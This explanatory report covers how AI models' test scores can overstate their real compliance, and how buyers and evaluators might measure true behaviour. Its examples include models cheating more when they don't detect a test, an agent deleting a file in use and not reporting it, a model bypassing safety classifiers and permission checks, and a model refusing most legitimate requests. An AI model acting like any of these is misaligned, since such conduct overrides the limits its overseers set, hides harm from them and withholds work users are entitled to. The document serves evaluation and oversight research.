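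Developers report on evaluation awareness in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. The same month, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 didn't always say so when it was aware of being tested. Counting mentions therefore gives only a minimum for how often a model is aware of being tested, especially since training can teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning.

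*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, using tools to read its internal activity, and a judge rated the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more meant that the evidence connected this awareness to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

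cheema objects that the system card says little or nothing about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A buyer needs to know both, because the 43 percent figure is compatible with a positive display gap, a negative one or almost none.

### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

The clearest sign of a positive gap comes from a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, the general-use version of Mythos 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 percent.

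Suppose the score came from runs with the added line, and ordinary use resembled the runs without it. The display gap on this task would then be 27 points for Fable 5.2 and 4 for Fable 5.1. But the experiment used a single artificial task and an unusually blunt announcement, and peralice calls the work very tentative. It was done in a couple of days.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, so a score based on those tests would have understated their true compliance. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring.

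Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the test's real purpose improved their results substantially, and telling them a false purpose made the results substantially worse.

This may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. The line added to Fable 5.2's prompt said that the benchmark measured agent behaviour, which nearly reveals its purpose. If this explanation is right, the size and direction of the gap depend on what a model takes the test to be about, and a buyer should keep the wording of an announced test the same for every model. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two studies used different models and tasks.

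Monitoring real use avoids the problem of announcements, but it can be hard to work out true compliance from the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, in monitored internal use at the company, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. This rate is a share of all monitored completions, while true compliance covers only cases where the rule applies. If a restriction got in the model's way in one completion in a thousand, a rate of 0.01 percent would mean the model broke the rule in 10 percent of those cases.

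### What a public score can tell a buyer

A buyer that doesn't want to write its own test can use a public one. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, publishes results from 17 benchmarks. One covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In an example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

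| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan writes the tests itself and keeps the items private to make it harder for developers to train on them. It pays for its public evaluations, according to Faisal, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It has a written policy on conflicts of interest. The tracker is good evidence that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat much more in these scenarios than the leading models do, because differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

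Smaller differences are less reliable. The interval for Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Suppose a buyer subtracts each cheating rate from 100 percent to get a compliance score and applies a softmax with β = 100. Astra's 3.3-point lead over Opus 5.5 then multiplies its odds of being chosen by about 27. If Astra's true rate were exactly 0.8 percent, the right factor would be 1.5 with Opus 5.5 at the bottom of its interval and about 1,100 with it at the top. A strong rule would therefore shift a lot of traffic based on a difference that the test measures only roughly.

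Buyers also can't use the tracker to learn how often these models would cheat in their own work. Its average isn't weighted towards the scenarios most common at a particular company, and a different set of tasks can change how the models compare. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie in the table, but on a benchmark that peralice helped to run, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent. The comparison also depends on which rule is tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models, which trail other models at avoiding cheating, were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

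Because Fable 5.2 responded to the line about a benchmark, its 4.1 percent may also be lower than its rate in ordinary use. Hsu and Arnesen's results show that it could instead be higher. To find out, a buyer would have to audit its own agents. With rates this low the audit would have to be large, since telling a cheating rate of 0.8 percent from one of 2 percent takes about 1,500 runs in each condition.

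Such an audit can explain less when the test items are private. A buyer can still replay its own cases as an announced test and compare the results with live work, which isolates behaviour that depends on being tested. But without access to new items like the tracker's, the buyer can't separate the effect of chance on the published score from the effect of differences between the tracker's scenarios and its own work.

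## Changing the measurement so that real compliance wins

A buyer that has estimated the display gaps in its pool can change the score so that they count for less. Let L be the fraction of each gap that survives in the new score:

m = t + L·g.

The original score has L = 1, and a perfect measure of true compliance would have L = 0. In the invented pool of four models, A has no gap, so it scores 0.90 at any value of L. C scores 0.70 + 0.25L, which is less than 0.90 when L is below 0.8. Removing just over a fifth of every gap therefore makes A the top scorer. If all the traffic goes to the top scorer, average true compliance rises from 0.70 to 0.90.

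Under the proportional rule, the average gap changes in the first round by

Δḡ = [L·Var(g) + Cov(t, g)] / m̄,

where g is still the gap on the original test. With Var(g) at 0.00875 and Cov(t, g) at −0.00625, the average gap shrinks if L is below about 0.71. Between 0.71 and 0.8 it grows at first, because C picks up some of the traffic that D loses, but A still ends up with nearly all the traffic.

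### How much a live audit has to count

Live audits are the most direct way to lower L. Suppose they have weight a in the score (a new use of the letter) and the announced test has the remaining weight. Suppose also that a model recognises an audit with probability p and then behaves as it does on the test. Its score is

(1 − a)(t + g) + a[p(t + g) + (1 − p)t] = t + [1 − a(1 − p)]g,

so L = 1 − a(1 − p), and A beats C when a(1 − p) is more than 0.2.

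The table gives the audit weight that a buyer must exceed to achieve this and two harder aims. The first is to shrink the average gap in the first proportional round, and the second is to make real compliance the better purchase for D's developer. The second aim requires L to be below one third, because a point of real compliance costs that developer three times as much as a point of display.

| Chance that a model recognises an audit | A outscores C | Average gap shrinks at once | D's developer buys real compliance |
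|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 29% | 67% |
| 25% | 27% | 38% | 89% |
| 50% | 40% | 57% | No weight is enough |
| 75% | 80% | No weight is enough | No weight is enough |
| 80% or more | No weight is enough | No weight is enough | No weight is enough |

The effect of audits depends on their weight multiplied by their secrecy, so a buyer can make up for some lost secrecy by giving audits more weight. But if models recognise four audits in five, C still ties with A even when the score consists entirely of audits. The last column shows that choosing well among existing models is easier than changing what developers do next. With secret audits at a weight of 30 percent, A comes first, but D's developer still gets more traffic for its money by spending on display.

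An audit's secrecy depends mostly on how the buyer runs it. If auditors pick real requests after the model has answered them, the model can't tell from a request that it will be audited, and p should be close to zero. Staged requests from invented customers are riskier because current models often recognise tests.

The formula is also pessimistic, because it assumes a model that recognises an audit recovers its whole gap. In the invented breakdown of Birch's 15-point gap, only 3 points came from behaving differently when tested. Most of the rest came from the narrow range of the test prompts, and Birch can't recover those points when the audit uses ordinary cases. Even if Birch recognised every audit, a weight of about 10 percent would bring Alder level with it.

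Small samples are a reason to set the weight well above the minimum. Suppose the buyer combines a 400-prompt test with 100 unrecognised audits of each model. At a weight of 25 percent, A outscores C about 74 percent of the time. At 30 percent this rises to 88 percent, and at 50 percent it is over 99 percent.

A higher weight also works faster. Under the proportional rule, the ratio of A's traffic to C's takes about 50 rounds to double at a weight of 25 percent, and 8 rounds at 50 percent. After 22 rounds at 50 percent, average true compliance is 0.87. Under the original score, it had returned to its starting value of 0.75 by then.

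The main drawback of auditing is the time it takes reviewers. At five minutes a case, checking 430 cases takes one person 36 hours per model, not counting the time spent finding requests to which the rule applies. Auditors also have to read customers' conversations, so an audit meant to protect policyholders would show their details to more people. Audits also fail if reviewers skim long conversations and miss breaches.

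### Eicher's simulation of better and worse tests

Eicher simulated many generations of models under different kinds of testing. Each model holds a fixed number of "beliefs". Each belief has a signal, which counts toward the test score, and a true value, which is its effect in the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative, without implying any intent to deceive.

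Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's fitness is the average signal of those beliefs. A softmax with selection strength β then picks the parents of the next generation. Children copy their parents' beliefs, and in some versions mutation swaps a few of them for random others. True value never affects reproduction directly, just as a router never acts on t. Eicher ran each setting 50 times.

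In the simplest version, the final share of deceptive beliefs depended mainly on the correlation between signal and value. With no correlation, the share rose from a quarter before selection to 35 percent, while with perfect correlation it ended at zero. Average fitness stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43 throughout, so the test results did not show how much true value the models had.

Changing the selection strength β made surprisingly little difference to the final share of deceptive beliefs, which stayed between 19 and 21 percent. Stronger selection brought the population there sooner. Without mutation, selection can act only on beliefs already present in the first generation, and much of the rest of the outcome depends on chance.

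Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs had high signals and high values, neutral ones were modest on both, and deceptive ones had signals as high as the benign ones but strongly negative values. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10 percent of the initial beliefs, 32 percent of the final beliefs counted as deceptive. Comparing these figures overstates the growth, because the 32 percent includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, and some neutral beliefs fit that description from the start. When the deceptive cluster supplied half of the initial beliefs, the final figure was 55 percent.

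Mutation greatly improved the test results without improving the models. At β = 15, it raised average fitness from 0.70 to 0.96. But with mutation, raising β from 1 to 15 slightly lowered average true value, from −0.058 to −0.083. Mutation steadily supplies new beliefs, and selection favours those with high signals.

The last set of simulations tried remedies. "Updated tests" added questions aimed at beliefs that were common in successful models, linked to bad outcomes or poorly covered by the old questions. "Better evaluators" gradually raised the correlation between signal and value. The table shows changes from the baseline.

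| Remedy | Change in fitness | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|
| Updated tests | +0.010 (not significant) | −0.060 |
| Better evaluators | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) |
| Updated tests, better evaluators and mutation | −0.006 (not significant) | +0.122 |

Updating only the tests reduced true value. Eicher suggests that targeting common deceptive beliefs may temporarily disrupt the population before it adapts. Another possible reason is that the simulation's fitness calculation still counts a deceptive belief's positive signal in the model's favour when a question activates that belief, so a new question can reward what it was meant to expose. Better evaluators reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, and the combination reduced it by 8.7.

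Eicher concludes that the combination also improves fitness, but the results show no significant change. Eicher also didn't test the remedies in pairs, so we can't tell how much mutation contributed to the combined result, if anything. Raising the correlation between signal and value is an assumption about evaluators rather than a method they could follow. It corresponds to lowering L, and the simulation doesn't model what that would take.

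Other simplifications limit how far the numbers apply to real models. In the simulation, beliefs act independently and their effects add up, all evaluators share the same standards, and mutation is random, whereas a real developer chooses training data with the test in mind. The results support the general conclusion that new questions help little if the evaluators marking the answers can't tell good behaviour from its imitation. A buyer can't use them to work out how often to change a test or how much true compliance would improve.

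### Tests that are private, new or kept out of training

A private test mainly affects the transmission term. All four developers in the pool trained on test-like prompts, and this training turned the gain from selection into a loss. If they hadn't known what the prompts looked like, they couldn't have trained on imitations of them, and the buyer would have kept the gain.

Test prompts are hard to keep private, though. Many models run on their developer's servers, so a buyer who tests one sends the developer every prompt. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the prompts or train on them, but the buyer can't easily check whether it complies. Replacing the prompts regularly limits the damage from a leak, but it means writing and marking new material for each round and rerunning every model on it, because scores from different tests aren't comparable.

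The insurer would do better to draw each new test from recent conversations than to write new prompts of the old kind, which would leave most of Birch's gap in place.

Developers can also keep one of their own measurements out of training and use it only to accept or reject finished models. This preserves the advantage of filtering over training, but it means they can't train on the failures the measurement finds, even when those are the most informative failures they have.

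A held-out test also becomes less reliable when a developer uses its results to choose among versions, because the test is then part of the selection. If ten equally good versions all comply 90 percent of the time, their scores on a 400-case test will differ by luck, and the best score will average about 92.3 percent. A fresh test would remove those 2.3 points, but not an advantage that a version has on all tests of this kind, so the developer should also limit how many versions it tries.

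### Scoring incidents and refusals

An incident-based score counts the breaches that come to light in ordinary use. It avoids the artificial test entirely, but people notice only some breaches. If they notice a fraction d of them, the score is

m = 1 − d(1 − t).

If d is the same for every model, the scores rank the models correctly but differ only slightly. With d at 0.1, A scores 0.99 and C scores 0.97, so a 20-point difference in true compliance shrinks to 2 points. A softmax router would need ten times the selection strength to favour A over C as much as it would if it used true compliance.

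If d differs between models, the ranking can be wrong. C breaks the rule three times as often as A, so it comes out ahead if people are less than a third as likely to notice each of its breaches. An incident score therefore favours models whose breaches go unreported, as well as vendors and customers who keep poor records. It also counts an incident only after someone has suffered the harm.

Incidents may be more useful as material for new tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to it and used the failures to build new evaluations. A buyer can also build tests from its own incidents, as long as it withholds some of the incidents from the developer.

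Scoring refusals changes which trait the buyer selects. Suppose a hypothetical model refuses most questions about policies. It never discloses an address, so its compliance score is 1.00, but it completes only 20 percent of legitimate requests, while A completes 90 percent. If the overall score gives compliance a weight of q and completed requests a weight of 1 − q, A wins only when q is below 0.875. At q = 0.9, the refusing model wins, and the insurer selects an assistant that fails to complete most legitimate requests.

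This requires a second set of test cases made up of harmless requests that look suspicious, and people to judge whether each refusal was reasonable. With a weighted sum, however, a model can make up for breaches by being more helpful. The insurer could avoid this by setting a maximum rate of unjustified refusals and judging compliance separately.

### Pass marks on a better score

Replacing a ranking with a pass mark ends selection among the models that pass, so it no longer rewards either display or improvement in those models. C scores 0.95 on the original test, so with a pass mark of 0.85, its display could fall by ten points without reducing its traffic.

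A pass mark alone doesn't remove models, such as C, that pass by appearing compliant, but combining it with live audits that the models don't recognise does. If these audits make up half of the score, B and C both score 0.825, and only A passes a mark of 0.85. If they make up the whole score, a mark of 0.75 lets through A and B, whose average true compliance is 0.85.

A buyer can reduce the effect of luck near the mark by requiring the lower end of the margin of error to clear the mark. With 430 audited cases, A's lower end would typically be about 0.87, which clears a mark of 0.85 but would clear 0.88 only with luck or a larger audit.

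### What happened when Europe tested cars on the road

European rules on car exhaust show what can happen when a regulator starts measuring under ordinary conditions of use. The Euro 6 standard, which applied to new models from September 2014, allowed diesel cars to emit up to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Laboratories measured this with the car on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds for about 20 minutes.

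In October 2014, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, published road measurements of 15 modern diesel cars. On average, they emitted about seven times the Euro 6 limit. A year later, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its cars contained software that detected the laboratory test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during it. Many other manufacturers' cars also emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. The limit was already a pass mark, so having a pass mark was not enough to stop manufacturers from only appearing to comply.

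From September 2017, new models also had to pass a test on public roads, with portable equipment attached to the exhaust. The road limit was at first 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams per kilometre, and fell to 1.43 times, or about 114, for new models from January 2020. Germany's Federal Environment Agency had estimated in 2017 that Euro 6 diesels emitted about 500 milligrams per kilometre in real driving. In 2019 it estimated that diesels approved under the road test emitted about 50.

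The road test was probably a major cause, but Volkswagen's scandal, the lawsuits that followed and the threat of city driving bans pushed manufacturers in the same direction. The test also covers only certain temperatures and driving styles, so some cars may still emit much more outside those conditions.

By comparison, the official figures for cars' carbon dioxide emissions still came from a laboratory. The ICCT estimated that real emissions exceeded these figures by about 8 percent in 2001 and by about 40 percent in the mid-2010s. A more demanding laboratory test, which the European Union introduced from 2017, reduced the gap to about 8 percent for cars new in 2018, but it had grown to 14 percent by 2022. Replacing a set of prompts with a new set that developers could study would similarly narrow the gap between apparent and real compliance without stopping it from growing again.

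### Evaluators inside AI companies

A buyer's own audits can't show how a developer trained a model, how many versions it tried or how well its internal tests work. Evaluators who work inside the developer might find out. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, which evaluates AI systems for scheming, lists evaluation awareness as one limit of such tests. It also points out that these tests couldn't have caught the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, which arose much earlier in development.

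Outside evaluators have also lacked editorial freedom. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account (METR, 2026).

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six members, whose access resembles that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's findings, but it can require redactions within categories defined in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

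In an early result of this arrangement, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators used a private version of the report and other unpublished data, and were free to disagree with Anthropic in public. They agreed that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

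However, readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information because they were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

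OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, but their terms are narrower than that.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI must formally confirm findings from staff conversations unless Apollo can establish them independently |
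| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run in the first phase |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks; no published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. He quotes Apollo's account that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and report when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

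Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar terms. OpenAI decides on each request for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment for the work. The full, unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside the company's management sees them.

Critics object most to the limits on the assessors' access to people and information. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that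 it expects to deepen the relationships. By early December, Apollo itself was calling the access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

Transluce's subject is the most relevant to a buyer worried about display gaps. If a developer's internal tests miss reward hacking, the developer has probably been choosing among versions by a score with a large L. METR's first assessment at Anthropic was about how much AI speeds up the company's research, so it doesn't estimate how well any model follows rules. None of these projects measures true compliance in a particular buyer's work, so the insurer would still have to audit its own conversations.

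The arrangements also depend on the companies' consent. The developer sets the scope, grants the access and makes or requests the redactions, whereas the theoretical case for strong audit rights rested on the assumption that evidence would not depend on the vendor's cooperation. The assessors' right to describe those limits publicly partly makes up for this, since readers can at least tell whether assessors found nothing or weren't allowed to look.

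Such access is also expensive. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation, and aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support such evaluation, including evaluators' funding, access and independence.
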